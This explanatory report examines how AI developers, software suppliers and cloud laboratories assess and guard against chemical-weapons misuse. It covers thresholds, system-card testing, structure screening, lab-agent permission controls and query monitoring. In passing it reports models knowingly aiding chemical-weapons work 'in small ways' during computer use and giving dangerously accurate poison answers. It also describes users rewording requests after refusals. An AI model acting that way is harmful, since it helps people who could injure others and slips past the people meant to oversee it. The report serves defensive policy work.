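Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons combined. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of such a background. A model reaches the second, CB-2, if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that currently limits the development of new weapons, so that a well-funded team would no longer need to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists.

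OpenAI has a similar first threshold, called High. According to the company's definition, which BGR reproduces, a model reaches this threshold if its "meaningful assistance" could help beginners who know the basics of the field make a biological or chemical weapon. Fortune (2025) reports that ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, was the first product OpenAI rated High. OpenAI, too, puts biology and chemistry in a single category. Cybersecurity is a separate category, in which OpenAI (2026) has rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, the highest level.

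Google DeepMind uses an even broader category, combining all CBRN risks, including radiological and nuclear ones, in one part of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. The framework is built around "Critical Capability Levels", which Google DeepMind defined in the previous version as levels at which models "may pose heightened risk of severe harm" unless the company takes countermeasures. For each level, the company sets out how it would limit misuse and how well it should protect the model against theft, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* by frontierrisk. Version 3.1 dates from April 2026.

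Other developers have used different kinds of threshold. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, started from catastrophic outcomes, including the spread of known chemical and biological weapons to people with low or moderate skill. Meta would then ask whether its model uniquely enabled somebody to cause such an outcome. The Frontier Model Forum notes that such thresholds connect a model directly to real-world harm, but that realistic scenarios are hard to define and test. In August 2025, xAI instead published a target for its safeguards, under which a released model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries. An outsider could check this figure more easily than a judgement about uplift, though it gives little indication of how dangerous the answers are.

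In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which develops its own models, published a framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that no model should cross. The laboratory tested a range of models and could not rule out that most had reached the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, which it too assessed as a single area.

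The thresholds of Anthropic and Google DeepMind concern severe or catastrophic harm. This matters more for chemistry than for biology because a chemical injures only the people it reaches, so many plausible chemical crimes would fall well below a catastrophe. A model could be quite helpful to someone who wants to poison a relative, as in the allegations in *Gates v. OpenAI*, without coming near CB-1. Refusal training and usage policies still apply in such cases, but the thresholds don't require the company to strengthen them.

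### What companies do when the evidence is unclear

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have applied safeguards when they were unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High and activated the corresponding safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice. Anthropic introduced stricter protections with Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could not rule out that the model gave significant help, according to a summary of the model's *System card*. For Mythos 5.1, the company said that it was difficult to be fully confident whether the model passed CB-1, but it applied the protections anyway.

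This is a much lower standard of proof than Gupta and colleagues used in their trial at Amazon. A company that adds safeguards whenever it cannot rule out that its model gives serious help might have added them even after that trial's result for chemistry. This caution seems reasonable for direct requests about known weapons, but it becomes harder to defend as safeguards extend to ordinary toxicology.

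The companies' judgement matters most at the second threshold. In June 2026, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, it decided with some uncertainty that Mythos 5.1 did not reach CB-2 either, but still restricted dual-use biology more tightly than it had for weaker models. In practice, then, its safeguards increase gradually as models approach the threshold.

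A company that sets its own thresholds can also revise them. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among its changes. Revising a definition can be sensible when experience shows that it was vague, but two findings of "not crossed" may then refer to different thresholds.

### How much of the testing concerns chemistry?

A system card is a developer's description of a new model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is a good place to check the criticism, made in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and elsewhere, that chemistry receives less attention than biology. For much of the testing, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse, because refusals would have hidden information the model could provide.

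None of the automated tests is about chemistry. Those for the first threshold involve planning how to obtain a virus, answering virology questions that include images, and designing DNA fragments. Those for the second involve designing RNA sequences and predicting whether the altered shells of harmless viruses will assemble. In another exercise, five biologists with PhDs worked with language model experts on a crop disease. A year earlier, nearly every named test for Claude Opus 4 was also biological.

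The expert red teaming does cover chemistry. Specialists try to develop a catastrophic scenario with the model's help, then rate how useful the model was. The scale runs from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, for insights that few experts in the world could offer. Two chemistry experts considered Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable specialist (a 3), and another gave it a 0. The biology experts' median rating was 2.

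Three ratings that differ this much are not enough to establish how dangerous the model is. The experts may have attempted different tasks, or one may have been much better at getting useful answers out of the model. But the two high scores deserve attention because experts in Amazon's trial also rated a model's chemical instruction well above its biological instruction. If models do explain chemistry better than biology, companies are doing most of their testing in the field that models explain less well. The next step would be to find out why the three chemists disagreed and to get ratings from many more chemists.

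The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 also found weaknesses that would matter in any laboratory. The model's plans were too optimistic, and it gave figures that were guesses, made errors of scale and rarely produced new ideas. Users who knew how to challenge it caught more of these errors, while others carried them into later work. This fits the evidence from the previous section that AI helps trained people more than novices.

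Anthropic's final argument about CB-2 is again mainly about biology. The company concludes that the model's poor judgement and lack of ideas limit its usefulness for developing novel biological weapons, and therefore that it does not cross the CB-2 threshold, which also covers chemical weapons. The conclusion may be right for both, since the same weaknesses would hamper a chemist. But designing a toxic molecule is a different task from altering a virus, and a model's ability at one is only indirect evidence of its ability at the other.

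The card for version 5.2 follows a similar pattern, judging by the passages that thezvi quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In one exercise, teams had 16 hours to work on a scenario about either rare earths, a group of metals, or viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 16 participants in each scenario, 14 working on rare earths and 13 working on viruses said they could not have finished in time without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the work done with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, and that work done with Opus 5.5 would take 8.4. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. These results show that the models save experts a lot of time, but neither scenario tests help with a chemical weapon.

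The blogger agrees that Mythos 5.2 does not reach CB-2, but objects that nobody outside the company knows what result would have meant that it did. MCNAIR reviewed the judgement on Mythos 5.1 and asked for new tests and an independent assessment. Both requests seem even more justified for chemistry, where outsiders have no automated results to check and the published ratings come from three people.

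Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) has the same basic structure, with CBRN as one of four risk domains alongside cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and machine learning research. A chemical weapons specialist can learn little from a verdict on CBRN as a whole unless the company also says how much of the evidence concerned chemical weapons.

There is a practical case for joint categories. Biology will usually reach the threshold first, given how severe a biological attack could be. If a model's knowledge of viruses triggers stronger safeguards that also cover chemistry, then chemistry gets the same protection without separate tests, which would be dangerous and expensive. But without separate tests, nobody learns whether the safeguards work equally well in chemistry. A classifier trained mostly on biological examples might miss dangerous chemical requests,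 block harmless ones, or both. A company could show whether this happens by publishing separate figures for how many harmful chemical requests it catches and how many harmless ones it blocks, without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

Anthropic and OpenAI have at least looked for people to do such work. Cyber Daily reported that in March 2026 Anthropic advertised for a policy manager for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives, at a salary of $245,000 to $285,000. Applicants needed at least five to eight years of experience in defence against chemical weapons or explosives. OpenAI sought a researcher on biological and chemical risks, for up to $455,000, to design new tests based on realistic threats and keep existing tests up to date.

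The Jerusalem Post relays a concern that efforts to harden models may expose them to more information about weapons. The risk is real if such material ends up in the main model's training data, but smaller if specialists use it to write rules, grade answers and train a separate classifier that outputs only a score. Specialists are needed because general AI engineers mostly do not know what a dangerous answer looks like.

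## How can molecule-design and synthesis-planning software be made safer?

Besides general-purpose models, chemists use specialised software to design molecules and plan syntheses. The OPCW group's final report lists three measures suppliers of this software could take: checking a user's identity and, where appropriate, affiliation and purpose; screening requests for prohibited or especially hazardous chemicals; and testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release.

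The group presents these options as possibilities and gives no evidence of how well they work. It took them largely from research on biological AI and laboratory services, in particular a 2025 paper by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*. The table shows how the options differ among the four kinds of product the group found.

| Kind of product | Checking users | Screening structures | Testing before release |
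|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud service | At sign-up, and again before sensitive features | On the supplier's servers, for every request | Possible, and the supplier can still change the model later |
| Software on a company's own machines | The supplier checks the company, which checks its staff | Inside the program, with alerts to the company | Possible, but customers may keep old versions |
| Open-source tool | Only if the developer restricts downloads | Built in, but users can remove it | Possible, and the developer's last moment of control |
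| Tool in an automated laboratory | The operator checks the customer | On the design, and again on the order | Possible for software and equipment together |

Pharmaceutical companies guard the structures of drugs they have not yet patented, and many would refuse to let a software supplier read their requests to screen them. The screening can instead run on the company's own machines and alert only its safety staff. This could catch an employee who misuses the software, but it would not protect against a company that itself wants a weapon.

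### Checking who the user is

The OPCW group suggests identity checks only for "advanced capabilities", so a student could still plan a route to aspirin without proving who they are. A supplier would have to decide which features count as advanced. Finding new routes to complicated molecules could reasonably count, since the public tools the group reviewed in 2025 were weak at it.

The case for checking users' identities is strongest in biology. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, propose three tiers of customer checks for biological AI tools, modelled on banks' anti-money-laundering rules. They argue that keyword filters and output screening are poorly suited to biology because nobody can reliably predict what a new protein will do.

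Identity checks are easy to apply to chemistry because they don't require any prediction about the molecule. The argument against screening applies less well, because although the effects of a small molecule are also difficult to predict, toxicity models already predict them well enough for safety work. A chemistry supplier therefore has less reason to choose between identity checks and screening.

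Checking a customer's purpose is harder than checking their name. The supplier usually has only the customer's statement, which may be false. But the supplier can compare that statement with later requests, and a mismatch is a reason to close the account. As with vetted access to general-purpose models, the burden falls mainly on people without a well-known employer. AI tools may make some of the checking cheaper. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reports that companies and universities are considering such tools to screen end users for export controls, and a small software supplier could use the same ones.

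### Screening requested structures

The simplest screen compares the requested molecule with a list, such as the CWC's schedules. It causes few false alarms because hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to ask for a listed warfare agent. But it misses everything not on the list. According to the OPCW group, thousands of possible relatives of known agents may be similarly lethal but fall outside current controls.

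A screen can instead look for a whole family of compounds. The supplier specifies a shared core and how the rest of the molecule may vary, and the program flags anything that fits. Several entries in the CWC's schedules already define families this way. Such a rule can cover molecules that nobody has made, but it can also flag some that are harmless or useful.

The broadest screens give each molecule a score, and the supplier chooses a cutoff and flags every molecule that scores above it. Some scores measure similarity to known agents. The program breaks the molecule and a known agent down into sets of small structural features, *A* and *B*. A common measure is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either, |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|, which is 0 if the molecules share no features and 1 if their sets are identical. Other scores are a model's predictions of how toxic the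 molecule is.

Broader screening flags more legitimate chemistry because useful molecules often work in the same way as dangerous ones. Some insecticides and dementia medicines act on the same enzyme as nerve agents, so they may share the features that a family rule or similarity score detects. Many cancer drugs are also designed to be toxic.

The toxicity system that the OPCW group cites has 87% balanced accuracy. If it were equally good at recognising hazardous and harmless chemicals, it would wrongly flag 13% of the harmless ones. A company that screened 10,000 harmless drug candidates would get 1,300 false alarms. A supplier could reduce false alarms by flagging only extreme predictions, since most chemicals that fail a safety test are far less poisonous than a warfare agent, but the screen would then miss more of the dangerous molecules.

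How much a false alarm disrupts legitimate work depends on the tool. A generative model may propose thousands of candidates, so a drug designer loses little if the software leaves out the most poisonous. A cloud supplier can also lock the toxicity penalty so that users cannot reverse it as Collaborations Pharmaceuticals did in its 2022 experiment. A pesticide company might find both restrictions intolerable. But someone using a retrosynthesis tool wants to make one particular molecule, so a refusal stops the work.

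Screening by list or score cannot apply the general purpose criterion, because the criterion depends on the user's purpose and the screen checks only the molecule's structure. A legitimate chemist and a poisoner who enter the same molecule get the same result, which will be wrong for one of them however good the list is.

Combining screening with identity checks therefore makes sense. A supplier could block listed warfare agents for almost everyone, and use the wider screens only to decide when a request needs a verified user or a human reviewer. Most pesticide chemists would then have to identify themselves once, instead of having requests refused every day.

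### Testing a tool before release

Pannu and colleagues recommend that developers first decide which capabilities would be dangerous, then design a test for each that suits the type of model. Developers should also set a threshold in advance and decide what to do if the model crosses it, such as removing data from the training set, trying to make the model unlearn something, or restricting access to certain users. A developer who sets the threshold after seeing the results will be tempted to set it just above them.

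Specialised models need different tests from chatbots. A model that outputs only molecules cannot answer exam questions, so its developers have to test it on computational tasks. For Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, evaluators adapted an existing protein benchmark.

The advice to test capabilities instead of checking for particular pathogens also applies well to chemistry. Pannu and colleagues argue that lists are inflexible and can create an unwarranted sense of security. A test based on a list would show whether a planning tool recognises known agents. Testing whether the tool can plan workable new routes to difficult molecules in general would be more informative, because that ability would also apply to agents nobody has listed.

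Developers can test this software on harmless molecules. In biology, testing a design eventually means making it, which could cause an accident, so the US government has asked for "peaceful proxy" tests. A chemistry team could choose harmless molecules that are about as hard to make as dangerous ones and try the proposed routes in a laboratory. The laboratory work matters because reactions can fail, as Steinöcker's did.

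Tests of chemistry tools need their own threshold, for example whether a tool would substantially help a trained chemist to cause mass casualties. Pannu and colleagues want developers to look first for capabilities that could lead to a pandemic, and they describe the harm from toxins and non-transmissible pathogens as "self-limited". That ranking is sensible for biology, but it would make almost every chemistry tool a low priority.

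Chemistry would also be borrowing from biology, which has little experience in making its own AI models safer. When Pannu and colleagues wrote, more than 100 people had signed a voluntary commitment to assess biological AI systems before release, but nobody had published an independent biosecurity assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures. In *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure Artificial Intelligence Development*, Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2025) called practical steps against AI-enabled biological threats "underdeveloped".

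A small university group may lack the money and specialists for such tests. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that a US government centre lead the testing of advanced biological design tools, including non-commercial ones. The same arrangement would suit chemistry, where government specialists could also keep the most sensitive test material confidential.

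Safety testing should cover use by AI agents as well as by people. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents built on language models. They found that the agents could handle initial interactions with specialised biological software, and concluded that this could lower the expertise a user needs. A chemistry tool that seems safe because only experts can operate it may therefore need a new assessment once an agent can operate it for non-experts.

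### Separating proposals from permission

An agent that can run laboratory equipment needs more than a filter on its answers. In the review *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation* (2025, updated September 2026), Kumar, Kumar and Lagun recommend separating capability from permission, so that the language model may propose an experiment but does not have unrestricted authority to carry it out.

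Suppose a chemist asks an agent to make a small batch of a painkiller. The agent writes a procedure and passes it to a separate program, which rejects any operation that is not on an allow-list. The program also checks that the laboratory permits the chemicals and amounts, that the chemicals are safe to combine, and that the equipment will stay within its limits. A person approves the important steps before a laboratory robot starts. The system logs everything, and an emergency stop works independently of the AI.

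Unlike a list of forbidden actions, an allow-list blocks dangers that nobody foresaw, but someone has to extend it whenever researchers want to try a new kind of experiment. Inventory limits are useful for a similar reason. Even if a user talks the agent into proposing something dangerous, the laboratory will not release a chemical that it does not stock or has reserved for approved work.

Kumar and colleagues warn against relying on one generative model to approve another. The second model may share the first one's weaknesses, so the same misleading request could get past both. The wording of a request has no effect on a simple program that compares a quantity with a fixed limit, although such a program is only as good as the limits people set.

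Human approval becomes harder to keep as laboratories become more autonomous. Kumar and colleagues distinguish five levels of autonomy. At the first, the AI only gives advice. At the second, it can use software but no equipment. At the third, it controls equipment while a person authorises key steps. At the fourth, it chooses and runs experiments by itself within a predefined safe domain, and at the fifth, it pursues longer projects with very little human help. Requiring a person to approve every experiment at the fourth level would remove most of the benefit of automation, so safety at that level depends largely on the limits of the safe domain. People should therefore set those limits carefully and prevent the agent from changing them.

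Some research systems already have parts of this design. Coscientist, an agent from 2023, used a language model to plan experiments and write code, while programmable laboratory interfaces carried out the physical actions. According to Pannu and colleagues, two of whom worked on Coscientist, its developers wrote that guardrails "must be put in place" against dual use. In a system that Pagel and colleagues presented in 2026, a language model extracts a procedure from the chemical literature and translates it into a formal language. The software then simulates the procedure on the available hardware before a robot runs it. The team used it to carry out six published syntheses on two robotic platforms.

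AutoLabs, another system from 2026, checks and corrects its own laboratory protocols. In tests of 20 configurations on five experiments, stronger reasoning models reduced errors in quantities by more than 85%. ChemLint, which connects language models to chemistry software, records the operations in a project file for later inspection.

The results for AutoLabs and for Pagel's system are good evidence that checks before execution can catch mistakes, but only weak evidence that they can prevent misuse, because a procedure for making a poison can be correct. A developer whose system already simulates each procedure before running it could screen the chemicals at the same point. A useful test would give such a system harmless stand-ins for forbidden chemicals and count how often it refused to make them.

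### Cloud laboratories and custom synthesis firms

A cloud laboratory can check an order regardless of which software produced the design. Governments discussed these laboratories in 2019 at a Paris meeting of the Australia Group, whose 43 participants coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019).

*Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem*, a SIPRI study by Brockmann, Héau and Maletta (2025), describes how an order usually proceeds. The customer creates a profile with personal details, an affiliation and payment information, then plans the experiment in the provider's software. Some customers send in their own samples. The laboratory runs the experiment, returns the data and sometimes ships the product. A provider could therefore check the customer at sign-up, the experiment before it runs, the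 samples when they arrive and the product before it leaves.

At least some providers have begun to screen experiments, after press reports and professional articles raised concerns. Brockmann and colleagues think screening is inherently difficult because there are few warning signs apart from listed chemicals, toxins and pathogens, especially when the work involves a new agent. They also question how well a provider could verify an affiliation. In their view, such checks would mostly be a bigger obstacle for a non-state group than for a state, which could work through a genuine university. This is a weakness because states are also the most likely to want a new agent.

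According to the study, any misuse would probably be limited to developing and testing an agent, because a cloud laboratory could hardly produce military quantities unnoticed. Automated laboratories also record every action, which could help investigators, but it may still be difficult to prove what the customer intended.

In a 2025 study of 15 cloud laboratory organisations, RAND warned that combining AI, automation and remote access creates specific risks without safeguards. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *no there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, objects that most of the 15 appear to be internal platforms and that only a handful serve outside customers. One provider's contracts reportedly start above $250,000 a year. New customers also need long consultations, in which staff ask about the experiment and its purpose.

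If that is right, the best customer check now may be a side effect of how inconvenient these laboratories are, and it will weaken as the laboratories become cheaper and easier to use. Kumar and colleagues report that in July 2026 the US National Science Foundation announced funding for 20 teams to build a national network of remotely accessible, AI-enabled laboratories with shared standards. This is a good opportunity to build in safety from the start, because the teams could agree on customer checks and permission controls before the network opens. Software for reviewing orders is still at an early stage. At a hackathon in April 2026, Gault built a prototype that looks for warning signs across a whole laboratory protocol, since individual steps may look harmless.

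The forum post treats contract research organisations, where people do the work instead of robots, as a greater concern. Their counterparts in chemistry include custom synthesis firms, which make molecules to order. Unlike design software, such a firm has much of the information that the general purpose criterion requires, because it knows the structure, the amount, the customer and the delivery address. An experienced chemist also reads the order and can ask why a customer needs so much of an unusual substance.

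The closest precedent is the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Private organisations took the first steps against misuse after scientists made poliovirus from chemicals in 2002, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). American practice has since developed through a series of reactions by companies and the federal government. Screening remains patchy worldwide. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) found that many providers, particularly in low- and middle-income countries, have no explicit duty to screen.

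More than two decades of DNA-order screening suggest that companies can start screening without a legal requirement, but that not all of them will. A synthesis firm that refuses a suspicious order loses the sale, and the public gains little if a competitor accepts it. Firms therefore have good reason to agree on common checks and to tell one another about suspicious orders, as far as competition and privacy law allow.

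### Can open-source tools have safeguards?

Anyone who runs an open-source tool can delete its safety checks, and the developer cannot enforce them on somebody else's computer, however the tool is designed. Critics can reasonably say that screening therefore inconveniences honest users without stopping a determined attacker.

Public retrosynthesis tools mostly return published routes, so an attacker would gain little by removing a filter from one. A tool that reliably found new routes to difficult molecules would be much more worrying. Its developers could offer it only as a cloud service, or publish the code without the trained model.

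When a model is kept on a server, other scientists cannot examine or improve it as easily, and a university has to pay for the service for as long as people use it. Pannu and colleagues note that academic norms and incentives favour the open release of code and models. A developer who withholds a model may lose citations and collaborators, so funders would need to reward caution and help pay for the servers.

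A check that users can remove is still worth including, because it can warn a chemist who has designed something dangerous by accident. Anyone who deletes it has also shown that they knew about it, which might matter in a later investigation.

The best answer to the objection is that someone who designs a chemical with an unprotected tool still has to make it or have it made. Cloud laboratories, synthesis firms and chemical suppliers can check an order without knowing what software the customer used, and the customer cannot alter those checks. They do not stop someone who already has a laboratory, the materials and the skill to use them.

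## Can monitoring of queries reveal an attempt to make a chemical weapon?

The classifiers in chatbots and the structure screens in chemistry software mostly check one request at a time. Monitoring looks for patterns across a user's requests over days or months, so it can detect an attempt spread across many harmless-looking questions.

A series of queries can be alarming even when the first means little on its own. Suppose somebody asks a chatbot how nerve agents affect the body, as students often do. A week later, the same account asks for help making one, rewords the request several times after the model refuses, and then asks how the police find out about such work.

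An automated system usually detects a suspicious pattern of queries first and passes the account to a human reviewer. The reviewer reads the flagged conversations and decides whether to drop the matter, suspend the account or inform the police. By then the model may have answered some of the questions, but the company can still cut off further help and warn someone who can intervene in person.

Monitoring is also a backup when a model fails to refuse. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), Anthropic found in tests that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 sometimes knowingly supported work towards chemical weapons "in small ways" when operating a computer. A reviewer who sees the whole history can add up small pieces of help that a filter on single requests can easily miss.

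### Which patterns are suspicious?

In its final report, the OPCW group recommended that the OPCW develop a list of indicators of AI misuse for authorities in member states, and proposed four kinds to start with. The table lists each kind with examples of innocent users who might also show it.

| Sign proposed by the OPCW group | Innocent user who might show it |
|---|---|
| Requests involving scheduled or highly toxic chemicals without a legitimate purpose | A toxicologist who never mentions their job |
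| Repeated or escalating high-risk requests | A safety officer working through a list of hazards |
| Anonymous or indirect access for sensitive tasks | A company hiding its research from competitors |
| Rapid work on new precursors or intermediates without a clear commercial or research reason | A drug designer on a confidential project |

The OPCW group took the signs on its list from a review of AI and synthetic biology, a catalogue of AI risks, and draft US guidance on general-purpose models. It calls the list a "living resource" and suggests workshops with national experts to develop it. The group gives no figures for how many attempts the signs would catch or how many innocent users they would flag, so the signs still need testing.

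Two of the four signs depend on the absence of a legitimate purpose. This fits the general purpose criterion, but it leaves the hardest judgement to a reviewer who sees users' requests but rarely their reasons. Combining the signs may also help less than expected, because innocent users can show several at once. A start-up developing a secret cancer drug might ask about very toxic molecules, hide its identity and try new intermediates quickly, all for the same commercial reason.

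National authorities rarely see what people type into chemistry software, so the companies that do see it would have to apply most of the list. The group also wants the list to cover unintentional misuse by careless or inexperienced people. A warning would usually be more useful to them than a suspension.

### How many alarms would be false?

Monitoring has the same problem with false alarms as classifiers that judge single requests, but a second check can reduce it. The following example uses invented numbers.

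If 10 out of 10 million chemistry queries are malicious, a filter that catches 95% of the malicious queries and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would raise about 9.5 true alarms and 10,000 false ones. Fewer than 0.1% of its alarms would be real. An independent second check that keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones would leave about 8.6 true alarms and 100 false ones, so about 8% of the remaining alarms would be real.

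The calculation is easier to extend using odds. The odds that a query is malicious start at about one to a million. Each check that flags the query multiplies these odds by the share of malicious queries it flags, divided by the share of innocent ones it flags. The filter multiplies them by 0.95/0.001 = 950 and the second check by 0.90/0.01 = 90, which brings them to about 1 to 12. A third check as good as the second would bring the odds to almost 8 to 1 in favour of a real attempt, but the three checks together would miss more than two of the ten malicious queries.

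This multiplication works only if the checks make different mistakes. If both are language models that react to the names of poisons, the second will flag many of the same toxicologists as the first. If it kept 20% of the false alarms instead of 1%, about 2,000 false alarms would remain, and only 0.4% of alarms would be real. The second check should therefore use different information, such as the account's history or the user's verified employer.

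The number of staff the company needs also depends on the second check. At ten minutes per alarm, 10,000 alarms would take about 1,700 hours, most of a working year for one person, and a reviewer who has found nothing in the first thousand may well overlook the real one. The 109 alarms left after a good second check would take 18 hours, so the company could have a chemist spend two hours on each instead.

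Even after both checks, about 12 out of 13 alarms would come from innocent queries. If a company suspended every flagged account or reported it to the police, most of the people affected would be chemists, crime writers and others who had done nothing wrong. At this stage an alarm justifies reading further or asking the user about their work. A reviewer who understands chemistry should generally check the case before the company suspends an account, and users need a way to appeal.

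The same people would also come under suspicion repeatedly. A toxicologist who sends 1,000 queries a year, each with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, has a 63% chance of triggering at least one. The real figure would probably be higher, because toxicologists ask about poisons more than other people do.

Monitoring whole accounts has a large statistical advantage because somebody seriously working on a weapon will probably ask many questions. If a filter caught half of these questions and its misses were independent, it would miss five in a row only about 3% of the time. A company that monitors accounts over time can therefore use a less sensitive filter, which raises fewer false alarms.

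The Frontier Model Forum's brief on biological misuse lists secretly slowing down suspicious users or giving them worse answers as an experimental alternative to suspending them. With so many false alarms, this would be reckless in chemistry, because a wrong answer about a hazardous reaction could injure an innocent chemist who had no reason to distrust it.

### What companies have disclosed

Companies have published little about chemical misuse, and the most informative figure comes from journalists. The Wall Street Journal found that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons in the summer of 2025, according to *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026). Specialists who later reviewed the exchanges judged some of the answers dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities.

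Hundreds of users are a tiny share of ChatGPT's customers, and outsiders cannot tell how many of them meant harm or how many others the system missed. But OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the queries concerned poisons. This is a good reason to question the companies' focus on biology in testing, since the people they catch seem to ask about poisons more often.

Anthropic publishes more about misuse in general. It analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but no comparable count seems to exist for chemistry. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven kinds of misuse, including biology and conventional weapons, but has no separate category for chemical weapons.

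Anthropic's closest cases concern toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. One researcher used Claude to build a collection of venom components and software to optimise them, with new painkillers among the stated goals. Another redesigned toxins for a national programme and asked Claude to describe them vaguely in progress reports. Anthropic's classifier let most of this work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices away from known weapons. The company banned both accounts for using Claude from regions it does not serve, but does not claim that the researchers meant harm.

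Reviewers who monitor chemists' queries would probably often find a worrying pattern but be unable to disprove a plausible medical purpose. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### When to tell the police

US law does not generally require AI companies to report such requests, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*, so each company sets its own rule. OpenAI says it informs the police when it identifies an imminent and credible risk of harm.

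A mass shooting in Canada exposed the weakness of that rule. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a user who had described gun violence scenarios to ChatGPT. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) describes how about a dozen employees reviewed the posts and the company banned the account without informing the police. Police said the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026).

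O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" in the account. OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may never mention the target, means and timing of an attack, and would now refer the same account to the police. O'Leary also disclosed that the person had used a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but it discovered this account only after the person's name became public.

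Imminence is an even worse test for a chemical weapon than for a shooting. The laboratory work may take months, and the police would ideally step in long before an attack is close. Somebody can also ask technical questions for weeks without mentioning violence. A better test might be whether the user seems to be taking practical steps, such as trying to obtain materials. Looser criteria send more innocent people's conversations to the police, so a company should loosen them only as far as the accuracy of its earlier checks allows. The people who asked ChatGPT about poisons in 2025 probably fell under the older criteria, and it is unclear how many OpenAI would report today.

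### Sharing warnings between companies

Banning a user achieves little if they can move to another service. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's members agreed to share safety information with one another (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). The agreement covers weaknesses in models (such as jailbreaks), threats, and dangerous capabilities, including those related to chemical weapons. According to the Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members have shared all three kinds of information, and the Forum plans a trial with AI companies outside its membership.

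The agreement may not cover the most obvious chemical case, in which somebody opens an ordinary account and asks about poisons without using a jailbreak. The Forum defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, and this person may not fit that category or either of the other two. The Forum's guidance on risky prompts, developed from the shared information, concerns biology and cybersecurity. The six companies in the pilot do not include suppliers of specialised chemistry software, who could contribute the most information about unusual requests for molecules.

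The scope is deliberately narrow. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, published in May 2026, explains that members may use the information only for safety and security, under rules that protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. The Forum also wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from compulsory reporting, because companies will share less if doing so exposes them to penalties. Both reasons are sensible, but they make an agreement between competitors a poor substitute for a channel to the authorities.

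Companies also warn one another directly. In one biological case, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave dozens of researchers access to AI models, and informed the affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days under new identities. The platform also used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse, so neither company could see all of the work from its own records.

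### Secrecy, privacy and software that nobody can monitor

Drug companies have even more reason to object to monitoring than to the screening of single structures, because the order in which a company examines molecules can reveal which disease it is working on and how far it has got. A supplier that stored these queries would hold some of its customers' most valuable secrets, and a thief could steal them all in a single break-in.

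On-site screening also answers most of this objection, because the supplier receives only confirmation that the program is running and perhaps a count of alarms. However, it prevents anyone from comparing patterns across companies.

The privacy objection is stronger for chatbots, because people tell them about illnesses and family quarrels, and a company that monitors for weapons has to scan those conversations too. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to have a legal basis for processing personal data, to collect no more than they need, and to keep it no longer than necessary. Anthropic argues that detecting misuse requires keeping at least some data. The platform in its biological case had used a service that keeps no record of conversations, so investigators could not see the content.

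A retention limit is a reasonable compromise. For example, a company could keep all conversations for a month and flagged ones for longer, let only trained reviewers read them, and log each time they do. But a 30-day record would never show the whole of a six-month project. Keeping a brief note of each flag after deleting the conversation would reduce this problem, because a reviewer could at least see that an account had been flagged before.

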